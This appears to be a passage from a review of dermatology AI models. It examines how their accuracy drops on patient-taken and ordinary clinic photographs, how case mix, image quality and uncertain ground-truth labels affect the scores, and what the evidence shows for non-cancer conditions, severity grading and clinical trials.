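Most models score lower on photographs from patients and ordinary clinics than they did in their original tests, partly because the pictures are poorer and partly because they show different skin conditions. The change in conditions seems to have mattered more for the best-studied broad model, which covers 419 conditions, but that finding doesn't transfer directly to tools that only detect cancer.

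Image quality and the mix of conditions usually change together. Rikhye, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Differences between Patient and Clinician Submitted Images*, compared 628 cases photographed by patients with 1,719 photographed by clinic staff, all from Stanford's electronic consultations. The patients' photographs were more likely to be blurred or to contain large areas that weren't skin. In the later years of the data, the clinics' photographs were more likely to show growths and to come from people aged 60 or over. If a model does worse on the patients' cases, readers can't tell from the score alone whether the blur or the mix of conditions caused the drop.

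### How good are patients' photographs?

In the studies that *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology* reviewed, about 5% to 20% of trained clinicians' photographs were of poor quality, compared with about 10% to 40% of patients' photographs.

Motivated patients also have trouble taking usable photographs. *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma* describes people treated for melanoma who sent in photographs of their skin for a nurse to check. Only 45 of the 188 photographs they first submitted were in focus. The nurse could make a decision from 79 of the 188 (42%) without asking for more. In 61 cases, the nurse asked for another photograph and the patient never sent one.

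Saade, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, measured what a worse picture costs when the patient stays the same. At a hospital in Beirut, 360 patients photographed their own skin with their phones. They did it again after brief advice on lighting, focus and framing, and then a trainee dermatologist took a third set. Doctors who had not met the patients diagnosed them from one of the sets, and the researchers compared their answers with the diagnosis made in the clinic:

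| Photographs | All 360 patients | 25 patients with skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, no advice | 79% | 76% |
| Patient, after brief advice | 84% | 90% |
| Trainee dermatologist | 87% | 86% |

The doctors scored about 8 percentage points lower with photographs that patients took unaided, and giving patients a few minutes of advice recovered 5 of those points. The cancer figures are too imprecise to rank the three methods. The study also left out patients whose diagnosis the clinic's own doctors couldn't agree on, so all the percentages would probably be lower in ordinary practice. A model's score might fall by more or less than the doctors' scores did.

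### A broad model moves to Stanford

Rikhye and colleagues made the main attempt to separate the two changes for AI. Their model had been trained on 41,290 cases, most photographed by clinicians. They tested it on consultations from 22 clinics around San Francisco, nearly all primary care practices. Three dermatologists judged each case from the photographs and a structured medical history, and their combined opinion was the reference standard. The researchers also scored the Stanford dermatologists who had answered the original consultations.

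They started with 2,500 cases, and the main results cover 2,250 patients. All figures are top-3 accuracy:

| | Clinician-taken photographs | Patient-taken photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.6% | 70.7% |
| Stanford dermatologists | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Model, case mix matched to its training data | 83.6% | 79.1% |
| Stanford dermatologists, same matched cases | 77.3% | 88.9% |

The model scored 82.6% on cases held back from its development data, 9 points higher than on the clinicians' photographs and 12 points higher than on the patients'. The 3-point difference between the two Stanford groups could easily be due to chance.

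Infections such as ringworm and shingles were more common in Stanford's cases than in the model's training data, while moles, contact dermatitis, and inflammatory conditions such as acne and eczema were less common. To see how much this mattered, the researchers drew 500 cases from each Stanford group in proportions that matched the training data. The model's accuracy rose by 10.0 points on clinicians' photographs and 8.4 on patients' photographs. The dermatologists' accuracy barely changed, so the model probably improved because it was better at conditions it had seen often, not because the matched cases were easier.

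Rikhye and colleagues also ran the check in reverse, resampling the model's own test cases to match Stanford's case mix. The model's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.9%. If case mix explained the whole drop, accuracy should have fallen to between 71% and 74%. By this check, case mix accounts for only about a third of the drop on patients' photographs and two fifths of the drop on clinicians' photographs.

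The two checks may disagree because matching by broad category hides differences within each category. For example, two sets of cases could each contain 15% infections, but these could be mostly ringworm in one set and various rarer infections in the other. The case mix clearly matters, but how much of the loss it explains is uncertain.

The model had often included the right diagnosis but ranked it too low. When it could list up to seven conditions, its accuracy rose to 84.6% on clinicians' photographs and 82.5% on patients' photographs. Those lists averaged about six conditions, according to the study's preprint, *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024). A family doctor may not find a list that long very helpful.

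### Four repairs

Rikhye and colleagues then tried four ways of adapting the model, using about a fifth of the Stanford cases to adapt it and the rest to test it.

The simplest fix rescales the network's output without changing the network. It divides each raw score by a number called a temperature before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers fitted a separate temperature for each of 11 groups of conditions. Suppose a photograph gets a raw score of 2.0 for eczema and 1.8 for ringworm. If the temperature is 1 for inflammatory conditions and 0.8 for infections, ringworm's score becomes 2.25 and it moves ahead of eczema. A single temperature for every condition would never change the order, so it couldn't change top-3 accuracy.

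The second repair retrains the whole network on its original training cases, resampled to match Stanford's case mix. The third adds Stanford cases to the training data, favoring conditions that were uncommon there. The fourth uses the same added cases but retrains only the network's last layer, which takes much less computing.

| Repair | Clinician-taken | Patient-taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
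| Rescale the scores | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrain on a matching case mix, then rescale | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Retrain with Stanford cases picked at random | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrain with Stanford cases of uncommon conditions | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| The same, then rescale | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| Retrain only the last layer with those cases, then rescale | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| Stanford dermatologists | 77.8% | 86.8% |

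The researchers fitted the rescaling temperatures on diagnosed Stanford cases, about 450 if they used a fifth of the total. A new clinic that wanted the same gain would probably have to collect and label its own cases, although the paper describes rescaling as a fix that needs only an estimate of the clinic's case mix.

The randomly selected cases help test whether Stanford's cameras and lighting were the main problem. If they were, almost any Stanford photographs should have helped. On clinicians' photographs, random cases added only 1.6 points, while cases of uncommon conditions added 11.1. That is good evidence that the model had been trained on too few examples of particular conditions. On patients' photographs, random cases added 7.4 points and uncommon conditions 10.5, so training on more of these patients' photographs, whatever the condition, may have helped there. But the patient-taken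 test set had only 400 patients, and the margins of error are about 6 points either way.

After the last repair, the model beat the dermatologists on clinicians' photographs and came within 3 points of them on patients' photographs. By then it had trained on cases from the same clinics, so this was no longer an external test. A hospital in another city should expect results closer to those in the first row until it has made its own repairs.

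### Does the case mix really matter more than the picture?

Rikhye and colleagues conclude that the model generalized well to both kinds of photograph and that the skin conditions were the main obstacle, but some of their results complicate this conclusion.

When the case mix was matched, the model was 6 points ahead of the dermatologists on clinicians' photographs but 10 points behind them on patients' photographs. The patients' photographs evidently gave the dermatologists enough information, but the model did not use it as well.

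In the clearest cases, where all three panel members agreed on the diagnosis, the model was also less accurate on patients' photographs (72%) than on clinicians' photographs (82%). The Stanford dermatologists scored 95% and 92%, respectively. The preprint's confidence intervals imply a gap of about 9 points for the model, give or take 8. There was no such gap in the cases where the panel disagreed, but the "correct" answer is less reliable in those cases, which would tend to hide a real difference.

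The gap in the clear cases doesn't prove that picture quality was responsible. Patients and clinicians may have photographed different skin conditions in those cases, and the paper doesn't break them down by condition. The researchers found no link between the model's errors and blur. Errors were more common only in pictures that contained a lot of clothing or background.

They found no link with skin tone either, but only 63 patients were recorded as having Fitzpatrick types V or VI. For the 10 who took their own photographs, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy was 35% to 97%.

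There are two reasons not to apply the conclusion to a malignant-versus-benign classifier. First, this model had already trained on clinical photographs, dermoscopic images and pictures taken by users, so a patient's phone photograph was similar to some of its training data. A network trained only on dermoscopic images would face a much larger change. Second, rescaling can move a condition such as ringworm up a list of possible diagnoses, but a binary classifier doesn't produce such a list.

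### One cancer score on six sets of images

Tests of ModelDerm are more relevant to cancer detection. It recognizes 184 skin diseases and can also give a cancer score. Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022), in *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, tested it on 1,282 images that people had posted to a melanoma forum on Reddit. ModelDerm's AUC for malignancy was 0.800, well below its results on hospital images. Other tests make a longer comparison possible:

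| Images | Photographer | Basis for the cancer diagnoses | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul National University Hospital | Doctors | Biopsy | 0.969 |
| Nine Korean university hospitals | Trainee dermatologists or professional photographers | Clinical or biopsy records | 0.946 |
| Edinburgh collection | Professional photographers | Biopsy | 0.925 |
| Reddit melanoma forum | Patients | Vote of five specialists | 0.800 |
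| MIDAS, from Stanford and Cleveland | Clinic staff | Biopsy | 0.68 |
| Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), from Stanford | Clinic staff | Biopsy | 0.65 |

ModelDerm did better on patients' photographs from Reddit than on clinic photographs from MIDAS or DDI. The MIDAS and DDI tests used only biopsied lesions, which are harder to classify. The tests also used different versions of ModelDerm, and the specialists who voted on the Reddit photographs may have missed cancers that a biopsy would have found. Still, the choice of lesions appears to affect the score at least as much as who took the photograph.

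Han and colleagues attribute the weaker Reddit results to poor image quality, but their breakdown only partly supports that. They judged 495 of the images (39%) inadequate. The AUC was 0.784 on those and 0.810 on the adequate ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Even on the adequate photographs, the AUC was far below that on the hospital ones.

At the same threshold, ModelDerm's sensitivity fell from 74.1% on adequate photographs to 52.6% on inadequate ones, while its specificity rose from 73.1% to 82.7%. It still ranked the lesions almost as well, but fewer of the inadequate photographs scored above the threshold. Someone with a melanoma would therefore be more likely to be falsely reassured if their photograph was blurred.

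Quality also affected ModelDerm's ability to name the condition. Its first choice was right for 43.2% of the adequate photographs and 32.9% of the inadequate ones. Six general physicians who looked at the same pictures did no worse on the inadequate ones (38.4%) than on the adequate ones (35.8%).

The researchers also tested ModelDerm on 340 teledermatology images taken by patients, most of which showed conditions other than growths. Its first choice was right 46.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% for dermatologists in an earlier study. They blame diseases that ModelDerm had never trained on, but only 35 of the images showed them. Leaving out those images would raise its accuracy to about 52%, still below the dermatologists' score.

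### Four published models in dermatology clinics

*Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking* (Chiou, Omiye and colleagues, 2024) tested published models, without adjusting them, on new patients. MIDAS covers 796 patients and 1,290 lesions, mostly from general dermatology clinics at Stanford. Staff photographed each lesion with a phone or tablet from 15 cm and from 30 cm, and also took a dermoscopic image. The main analysis used the 1,046 lesions that doctors biopsied.

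The study tests AI on photographs from ordinary dermatology clinics more than on photographs from patients. Patients or their family doctors submitted 260 of the 3,830 images, but only 13 of those 260 showed a biopsied lesion and were included in the main analysis.

The table gives sensitivity first and specificity second. The target is melanoma for ADAE and any skin cancer for the others:

| Model | Type of image | Earlier result | Result on MIDAS |
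|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE | Dermoscopic | 96.8% / 37.4% | 96.9% / 13.1% |
| HCI, trained on HAM10000 | Dermoscopic | 58.7% / 93.3% | 58.2% / 77.5% |
| ModelDerm | Ordinary photographs | 62.7% / 90.0% | 46.8% / 79.0% |
| DeepDerm | Both | not comparable | 28.0% / 84.1% |

The dermatologists who examined the patients had a sensitivity of 78.4% and a specificity of 80.0%, based on the diagnosis they thought most likely before the biopsy.

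In MIDAS, ADAE again caught nearly all the melanomas but cleared only about one in eight of the other lesions, down from more than a third in PROVE-AI. Its AUC fell only slightly, from 0.857 to 0.82, so it still ranked lesions reasonably well, and the threshold was the larger problem. The different mix of lesions explains little of the change. PROVE-AI included only lesions that doctors wanted to biopsy to rule out melanoma, while MIDAS included many that looked like other cancers, but ADAE's specificity was still only 17.0% when Chiou and colleagues limited the test to moles, melanomas and related growths.

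The HCI model's specificity fell by 16 points even though the researchers had removed images of diseases outside its seven categories, so unfamiliar diseases can't explain the drop. The remaining lesions may have been harder to classify, or the pictures may have been different.

When DeepDerm misclassified a cancer, it most often labeled it as an inflammatory condition, a mistake a binary classifier can't make because it has no such category. In the 2019 ISIC contest, programs that had no category for rashes often labeled them as cancer. A model with that category can recognize rashes, but it can also mislabel a cancer as a rash.

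Chiou and colleagues say that DeepDerm's accuracy at sorting images into benign, malignant and inflammatory fell from 72.1% to 43.3% on MIDAS. But 72.1% is the accuracy of the 2017 network that Esteva and colleagues built. DeepDerm is a later imitation of it, so part of the drop may come from differences between the two networks.

Comparing photographs of the same lesions taken from two distances shows how the picture itself affects the results. DeepDerm's sensitivity for cancer was 17% on photographs taken from 30 cm, 30% from 15 cm and 37% on dermoscopic images. ModelDerm also did better on cancers from the shorter distance. However, DeepDerm recognized fewer of the inflammatory conditions from 15 cm than from 30 cm. Patients who get no instructions will choose their own distance, and that choice can affect whether DeepDerm catches a cancer.

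### 1.7 million requests with no known diagnosis

ModelDerm is also a free website where anyone can submit a photograph. In *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea* (2025), Han, Cho and colleagues analyzed 1,691,032 requests from 228 countries and territories. Nobody knows what conditions the users had, so the researchers estimated sensitivity and specificity from different sources.

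The sensitivity test used 152,443 photographs of 70 diseases from nine Korean university hospitals. A cancer counted as caught if any of ModelDerm's top three diagnoses was malignant, which happened for 78.2% of the cancer images. Its top-3 accuracy for naming the exact disease was 66.6% across all 70 diseases.

They estimated specificity from requests to the website. ModelDerm included a cancer in its top three diagnoses for 12.0% of requests from Korea. Because skin cancer is rare, they assumed that all these warnings were false, which gives a specificity of 100% − 12.0% = 88.0%. The same method gives 90.0% worldwide. In the hospital collection, specificity was 93.0% on benign and malignant growths.

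The researchers present 78.2% as the most users could expect and 88.0% as roughly the least. Both descriptions are reasonable. Professional photographers or trainee dermatologists took the hospital pictures with high-end cameras, and the researchers cropped each one around the lesion and discarded blurred or ambiguous ones. Some of the website's warnings must also have been correct, so its true specificity would be a little higher than 88.0%.

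Reading the two numbers as a pair is misleading. On Reddit, poor photographs lowered ModelDerm's sensitivity by 21 percentage points and raised its specificity by 10. If the website receives many poor photographs, they may partly explain why it gives so few warnings, and its sensitivity could be far below 78.2%. A website that never mentioned cancer would have a specificity of 100% by this method. To find the website's real sensitivity, researchers would need to follow users until they had a diagnosis.

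### A collection that didn't select for cancer

Ward and colleagues built SCIN from photographs volunteered by people searching the internet about their skin. It is one of the few public sets that come close to what patients photograph at home. It contains 5,033 cases collected between March and November 2023, each with one to three photographs. Volunteers could add their age, sex, skin type and symptoms. Unlike the builders of most earlier collections, Ward and colleagues did not select cases by condition or skin type.

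*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested general multimodal models on SCIN and describes how the dataset was labeled. One to three dermatologists reviewed each case and listed up to three diagnoses in order. A first choice counts as 1, a second as 1/2 and a third as 1/3, and the totals are scaled to add up to 100%. For example, if one dermatologist writes "eczema, psoriasis", the second writes "psoriasis", and the third writes "eczema, ringworm, psoriasis", then eczema gets 2 points, psoriasis 1.83 and ringworm 0.5, which become 46%, 42% and 12%. A test that accepts only the top diagnosis would mark psoriasis wrong, although all three dermatologists listed it.

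Many of the photographs were hard to judge. Three dermatologists reviewed 716 of the public cases, and all three considered the images good enough to diagnose in only 318 (44%). Dolphin and Knowles could separate the three dermatologists' answers in 78 of those cases. One dermatologist's first choice matched the top combined diagnosis of the other two 28.6% of the time, though these 78 were harder than average. Disagreement among the dermatologists limits a model's score against such labels, as do the model's own mistakes.

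SCIN and the ModelDerm website both collect pictures from the public, but their contributors seem to photograph very different things. About 5% of the labeled SCIN cases showed a growth. ModelDerm's first choice was a benign growth for 47.0% of its requests and a cancer for another 1.9%. Some of that gap could come from ModelDerm mistaking other conditions for growths, but people who visit a website known for assessing skin cancer are also probably more worried about moles than people who have just searched for an itchy rash. To learn how a tool will perform for the public, a developer therefore has to decide which members of the public it is for and test it on the photographs they send.

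## How good is the evidence for rashes, acne, infections and other non-cancer conditions?

The evidence for these conditions is weak, even though published accuracy figures are often around 90%. Most researchers tested their models on images from the same source as the training images. In the few tests on images from elsewhere, models missed many more cases of inflammatory disease, such as eczema and psoriasis. Some tests in real clinics have had better results, but the randomized trials that appeared in 2025 were about acne skincare and eczema management, not diagnosis from a picture.

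### 64 studies of 144 diseases

The most thorough account is a systematic review published in 2023. The reviewers searched five databases for studies that applied deep learning to images of skin, hair or nail disease, excluding wounds and benign or malignant lesions. From 13,857 records dated January 2000 to June 2022, they kept 64 studies, which covered 144 diseases. Acne appeared in 30 studies, psoriasis in 27 and eczema in 22. Rosacea, a chronic facial redness that often comes with bumps, appeared in 12, as did vitiligo, in which patches of skin lose their pigment. Of the 64 studies, 52 aimed to diagnose disease and the other 12 graded its severity.

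The reviewers rated 59 of the 64 studies (92%) at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in design or reporting could have distorted the results. They had serious concerns about whether the results of 62 studies (97%) would apply in practice. Only 9 studies (14%) used independent external data, and 8 of those had a high risk of bias. Twelve (19%) reported the ethnicity or skin type of the people pictured. The reviewers found no randomized trials.

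The test sets were also small, with a median of 331 images. Only 8 of the 52 studies that tested a model reported how many people were in the test set. At three photographs per person, 331 images would show only about 110 people. A model could also get an inflated score if photographs of the same person were in both the training and test sets.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, looks good for the common diseases. These are medians, with the number of results in brackets:

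| Condition | All results | External tests only |
|---|---|---|
| Acne | 94% (11) | 92% (2) |
| Eczema | 93% (9) | 96% (2) |
| Psoriasis | 89% (8) | 74% (1) |
| Skin infections | 88% (17) | 59% (7) |

One or two external results per disease are too few to show that models handle eczema better than psoriasis. The medians are also somewhat optimistic, because the reviewers used the best result when a study reported several versions of a model.

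Sensitivity and specificity give a clearer view of the problem:

| Group of conditions | Sensitivity, all | Sensitivity, external | Specificity, all | Specificity, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory disorders | 77.3% (47) | 58.1% (12) | 97.8% (40) | 99.5% (10) |
| Skin infections | 76.9% (33) | 70.2% (17) | 98.9% (25) | 99.1% (13) |
| Acne, rosacea and related disorders | 87.4% (19) | 86.9% (4) | 96.9% (15) | 94.4% (2) |

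In external tests, the typical model missed the inflammatory disease being tested for in about 42 of every 100 people who had it, but very rarely diagnosed it in people who didn't.

The bracketed numbers in the review's tables must be counts of results for single diseases, although they are labelled as studies, because only 9 studies used external data and the infections row has 17 external results. A study of a broad model adds one result for each disease, so the 12 external results for inflammatory disorders are not 12 independent confirmations. Broad models also cover more of the rarer diseases, which may explain part of the fall from 77.3% to 58.1%. But the "all" columns include the external results, so the gap between internal and external tests is probably wider than it looks.

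### A rosacea detector that is 99.7% accurate

The review has one external result for rosacea, with a sensitivity of 41.7%, a specificity of 99.8% and a positive predictive value of 35.7%. Those percentages fit a test of about 5,000 people, 12 of whom had rosacea:

| | Rosacea | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| Model answered "rosacea" | 5 | 9 |
| Model answered something else | 7 | 4,979 |

The model identified 5 of the 12 rosacea cases (41.7%), and 5 of its 14 rosacea diagnoses were correct (35.7%). Its accuracy for rosacea was 99.7%, with 16 mistakes in 5,000 people, but a model that never diagnosed rosacea would have been slightly more accurate, with 12 mistakes.

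A model can have high accuracy for any disease that makes up a small part of a test without ever detecting it. If a test covers 40 equally common diseases, each accounts for 2.5% of the cases, so answering "not this one" every time is 97.5% accurate. High specificity is also easy to reach, because most of the cases without the disease look nothing like it.

The low predictive value applies to that group of patients and would not hold everywhere. In a clinic where 5% of patients had rosacea, about 92% of the model's rosacea diagnoses would be correct if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, but it would still miss 7 of every 12 cases.

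### Finding the right answer without a biopsy

All of these figures assume that somebody knew the correct diagnosis, which can be hard to establish. Rosacea, for example, has no objective biochemical test, and its appearance under a microscope is not specific to it (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network for the Diagnosis and Classification of Rosacea*).

Of the 64 studies in the 2023 review, 15 did not report how they established the diagnosis. Another 36 relied on clinicians' assessments of the images, and in 9 of those the clinicians were not dermatologists. The remaining 13 used other standards, such as blood tests, biopsies and curated databases, or a mixture.

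The simplest method is to accept the diagnosis of the doctor who saw the patient. That doctor has more information than a photograph provides, but the diagnosis is still one person's opinion. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that a model trained on one expert's labels learns that expert's version of the standard.

A panel reduces the dependence on one person's judgment. In the Stanford test of a 419-condition model, Rikhye and colleagues had three dermatologists review each case separately. Each dermatologist listed possible diagnoses and rated their confidence in each one from 1 to 5. The researchers ranked the diagnoses by these ratings and weighted each one by its rank, as in SCIN, the collection of volunteers' photographs. Diagnoses with equal ratings shared their weight. The diagnosis with the most weight across the three lists counted as the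 correct answer.

A weighted list keeps more information than a vote because it also records close second choices. But the panel saw only photographs and a structured history, so all three members could make the same mistake when the photographs did not show the important clue.

Laboratory tests and follow-up can provide some of the evidence a panel lacks. A skin scraping can show fungus under a microscope, and a patch test can identify a contact allergy. The response to treatment can also help. If a ring-shaped rash gets worse with a steroid cream and then clears with an antifungal, it was very likely ringworm. But the response is often ambiguous, because many rashes clear up by themselves and steroid creams calm both eczema and psoriasis. Patients who recover may also not come back, so a study that depends on follow-up can lose many of its easiest cases.

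Biopsies help with some inflammatory diseases. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented differential diagnosis of granulomatous rosacea and lupus miliaris disseminatus faciei*, used them to distinguish two facial diseases that look alike. Their study looked back over 23 years and included only 96 patients, which suggests that such cases accumulate slowly. Even a biopsy isn't always decisive, because experts reading skin samples under a microscope reach only moderate agreement, according to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025).

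### The highest score a model can reach

Disagreement between experts limits how well any model can score. In a test of 100 photographs, for example, dermatologists might all agree on 50 and split on each of the other 50, with 60% diagnosing eczema and 40% psoriasis. If a randomly chosen dermatologist labels each photograph, a model does best by answering "eczema" for all 50 disputed photographs, which would match about 30 of their labels. Its highest expected score is therefore 80%.

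A majority vote of three dermatologists raises that limit only slightly, to about 82%, because the vote would be eczema 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). With a very large panel, the vote would almost always be eczema, and a model could score nearly 100% even if some of the labels were wrong. If 20 of the 50 ambiguous patients really had psoriasis, the panel and the model would both misdiagnose those 20.

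Top-3 accuracy also hides the disagreement, because a model that listed both eczema and psoriasis for every ambiguous photograph would be scored correct every time, even if it couldn't tell them apart.

A model can score above these limits if the same dermatologist labels both the training and the test images. If she labels every borderline elbow rash as psoriasis, for example, the model can learn that habit and agree with her almost perfectly, but do worse against a colleague's labels. This may be one reason accuracy is so often higher on internal tests than on external ones.

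Dermatologists can disagree widely about difficult cases. In the 78 difficult SCIN cases that Dolphin and Knowles examined, one dermatologist's first choice matched the combined top diagnosis of the other two less than a third of the time.

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, measured how such disagreement affects a model's score. They used photographs for which several dermatologists had each ranked the possible diagnoses, out of 419 conditions. For each case, they generated 1,000 plausible sets of weights for the diagnoses instead of keeping only the diagnosis with the most weight. They scored each model against every set and averaged the results.

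In at least a quarter of the cases, the leading diagnosis was clearly uncertain. Top-3 accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favorable sets of weights, and the usual method typically overestimated performance. The size of the effect depends on how much the researchers trust each dermatologist, which they had to assume.

In one of their examples, six dermatologists assessed the same lesion. Two ranked hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, alone in first place. One put melanoma first, one ranked hemangioma, melanoma and skin tag equally, and the other two preferred different diagnoses. Hemangioma comes out ahead under the usual weighting, so a model that listed hemangioma and two kinds of mole would count as correct even though it left out melanoma. With one version of the new method, that model scored 0.70, while a model that listed both hemangioma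 and melanoma scored 1. Some cases remained very uncertain even after the researchers sorted all 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk, so disagreement can also affect advice about whether to see a doctor.

### Grading severity is a different task

Many people with eczema or psoriasis already know what they have. Their doctor needs to know how bad it is and whether the treatment is working. Dermatologists measure this with scores such as the Psoriasis Area and Severity Index (PASI) and the Eczema Area and Severity Index (EASI), which combine the amount of skin affected with grades for signs such as redness and thickening. Testing how well a model scores severity doesn't show whether it can recognize the disease.

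Automatic grading would save time. In *Construction and Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Assistant Decision-Making System* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), dermatologists at a hospital in Chengdu, China, estimate that an experienced colleague needs about 20 minutes to score eczema severity with the EASI, but the dermatologists have 5 to 10 minutes for each patient.

*Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence models in evaluating inflammatory skin disease* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of severity grading published from 2017 to November 2023. The pooled results of 12 of them gave a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 96.2%. Sensitivity here is the share of pictures with a given grade that the model put in that grade, and specificity is the share of all other pictures that it kept out of that grade. A model that chose among four grades at random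 would have a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 75%, so the 96.2% is less impressive than it looks.

Sensitivity was about 92% for atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), 81% for acne and 71% for psoriasis. The psoriasis results also varied by grade:

| Dermatologists' grade for psoriasis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 98.5% |
| Mild | 78.9% | 82.2% |
| Moderate | 73.4% | 85.9% |
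| Severe | 60.3% | 98.0% |

Sensitivity was lowest for the least and most severe grades of psoriasis. Cai and colleagues call the performance on those grades promising, but that is true only of specificity. The models put about 40% of severe psoriasis in a different grade, which could matter a great deal to a patient who needs stronger treatment. The margins of error are wide, and the 95% interval for sensitivity on the severe grade runs from 46% to 73%.

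The studies of severity have many of the same weaknesses as those of diagnosis. Only one of the 45 was prospective, and only 4 used test images from a different source. Forty-four used an expert's opinion as the correct grade. Doctors often disagree about severity, which again limits the best possible score. None of the studies compared the model's grade with patients' own reports of symptoms such as itching.

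*Remote assessment of eczema severity via AI-powered skin image analytics* (2024) covers 25 studies of eczema photographs. Thirteen aimed to find the affected area, and the other 12 aimed to predict severity. Only 28% of the studies reported the patients' age range, and 16% reported the range of skin types. Just over half (52%) used only private images, and only 17% released their code, so other researchers would have trouble checking most of the results.

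Missing information about skin type is a particular problem for grading because redness is one of the main signs. On darker skin, inflammation can look violet or gray, and Cai and colleagues note that clinicians frequently underestimate it. A model trained on those clinicians' scores would learn to underestimate it too, and testing the model against similar scores would not reveal the error.

In a larger prospective study published in July 2026, *Educational Artificial Intelligence Software to Support Assessment of Atopic Dermatitis Severity*, Yamanaka, Pak and colleagues collected 3,676 smartphone images from 1,016 patients at 16 institutions in Japan. They trained a model to score four signs of eczema from uncropped pictures taken under uncontrolled conditions, which is closer to how patients would use such a tool. The study comes largely from staff at the drug company Pfizer, and all the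 institutions are in one country.

### Tests in clinics

The best results for common conditions come from clinics in India, where Pangti and colleagues tested a phone app that recognizes 40 skin conditions. *Emerging Uses of Artificial Intelligence in Chronic Dermatologic Disease* gives the number of patients as 5,014, all with skin of color. *Artificial intelligence for skin cancer detection and classification for clinical environment* reports that the app's first choice was right 75.1% of the time and that its first three choices included the correct diagnosis 89.6% of the time. On stored images, its first choice had been right 76.9% of the time, less than 2 points higher than in the clinic.

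*Efficacy of an Artificial Intelligence App (Aysa) in Dermatological Diagnosis* reports a test of another app on 700 patients. Its first choice was right for 71% of them, but the results differed widely by disease:

| Condition | Share the app named as its first choice |
|---|---|
| Vitiligo | 97.0% |
| Acne | 93.2% |
| Psoriasis | 81.0% |
| Ringworm and related fungal infections | 72.2% |
| Lichen planus, an itchy inflammatory disease | 27.7% |

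The app's first diagnosis was correct for only 10% of malignant tumors. This is the opposite weakness to that of a classifier trained only on lesions, which may mistake a rash for cancer. The app's average accuracy across all diseases would be a poor guide to how far a patient with acne or a patient with a tumor should trust it.

Ivanovic and colleagues reviewed studies up to March 2025 and found only three that tested AI in teledermatology or primary care. One concerned melanoma and another was the Aysa test. In the third, a French proof-of-concept study of common skin diseases by Le Lay and colleagues, top-3 accuracy was 90%.

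### Do the studies from 2025 and 2026 change the picture?

The evidence on severity and treatment has grown somewhat, but the evidence on diagnosis has changed little. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled precision medicine for inflammatory skin diseases*, still report a lack of substantial research on inflammatory disease. They also say ways are still needed to distinguish inflammatory conditions from infections and cancers, which is one of the first things a family doctor has to do.

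*Enhanced Diagnosis of Generalized Pustular Psoriasis With the Legit.Health Device* (Medela, Hernández Montilla and colleagues, 2026) examines whether software helps clinicians recognize a rare and serious form of psoriasis. It was a reader study, in which several clinicians assess the same set of cases, so it could not measure whether patients got better care. Most of the researchers work for the software's maker or the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim.

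A randomized trial has tested machine learning in acne, but the model recommends skincare products and does not diagnose. In *Effectiveness of a Machine Learning-Enabled Skincare Recommendation for Mild-to-Moderate Acne Vulgaris*, Ghazanfar, Al-Mousawi and colleagues (2025) tested a system from the Danish skincare company NØIE that uses a questionnaire to recommend a cleanser and a cream. One group used the recommended NØIE products for eight weeks, and the other group chose their own products. Two dermatologists who did not know each person's group graded before-and-after photographs on a scale from 0 to 4.

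Acne improved by an average of 0.32 points in the group given recommendations and 0.09 points in the group that chose its own treatment, a difference of less than a quarter of one grade. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. Ivanovic and colleagues describe this as the system significantly outperforming self-selected treatment, but a significant change in only one group doesn't show that the groups differed from each other.

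The trial's results cover 68 people, after the researchers removed 14 others for not following instructions, 5 from the recommendation group and 9 from the other. Such removals can upset the balance that randomization creates. The trial also can't separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the creams, because only one group received NØIE's products.

The eczema trial planned in Chengdu is closer to a test of image-based AI. The protocol calls for 232 patients with moderate to severe atopic dermatitis, half of whom will use an app that grades their photographs and calculates their scores. The researchers hope to raise the share who meet all five treatment targets at 12 weeks from 35% to 55%. All the patients will already have a diagnosis, so the trial won't test whether the app can recognize eczema. The app will also send reminders about medicine and appointments, so any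 benefit could come from the reminders instead of the grading.

Randomized trials of diagnostic AI are feasible in ordinary practice. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a trial in which AI analysis of electrocardiograms raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. The skin study it describes prospectively tested a melanoma app in Sweden. The app's AUC was 0.960, but every lesion went through the usual examinations regardless of the app's result, so the study couldn't show whether using the app changed patients' care.

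## Do models that cover many diseases close the gap?

Models that cover many diseases close part of the gap, because they can name eczema or ringworm and a malignant-versus-benign classifier can't. But their answers are often wrong. In a large hospital test of models that answer in free text, the best one, given only photographs, had the right diagnosis among its top three in only a quarter of cases. In a much smaller test on patients' own photographs, a cheap model did about as well as an individual dermatologist on some measures. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

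### Learning from unlabeled pictures

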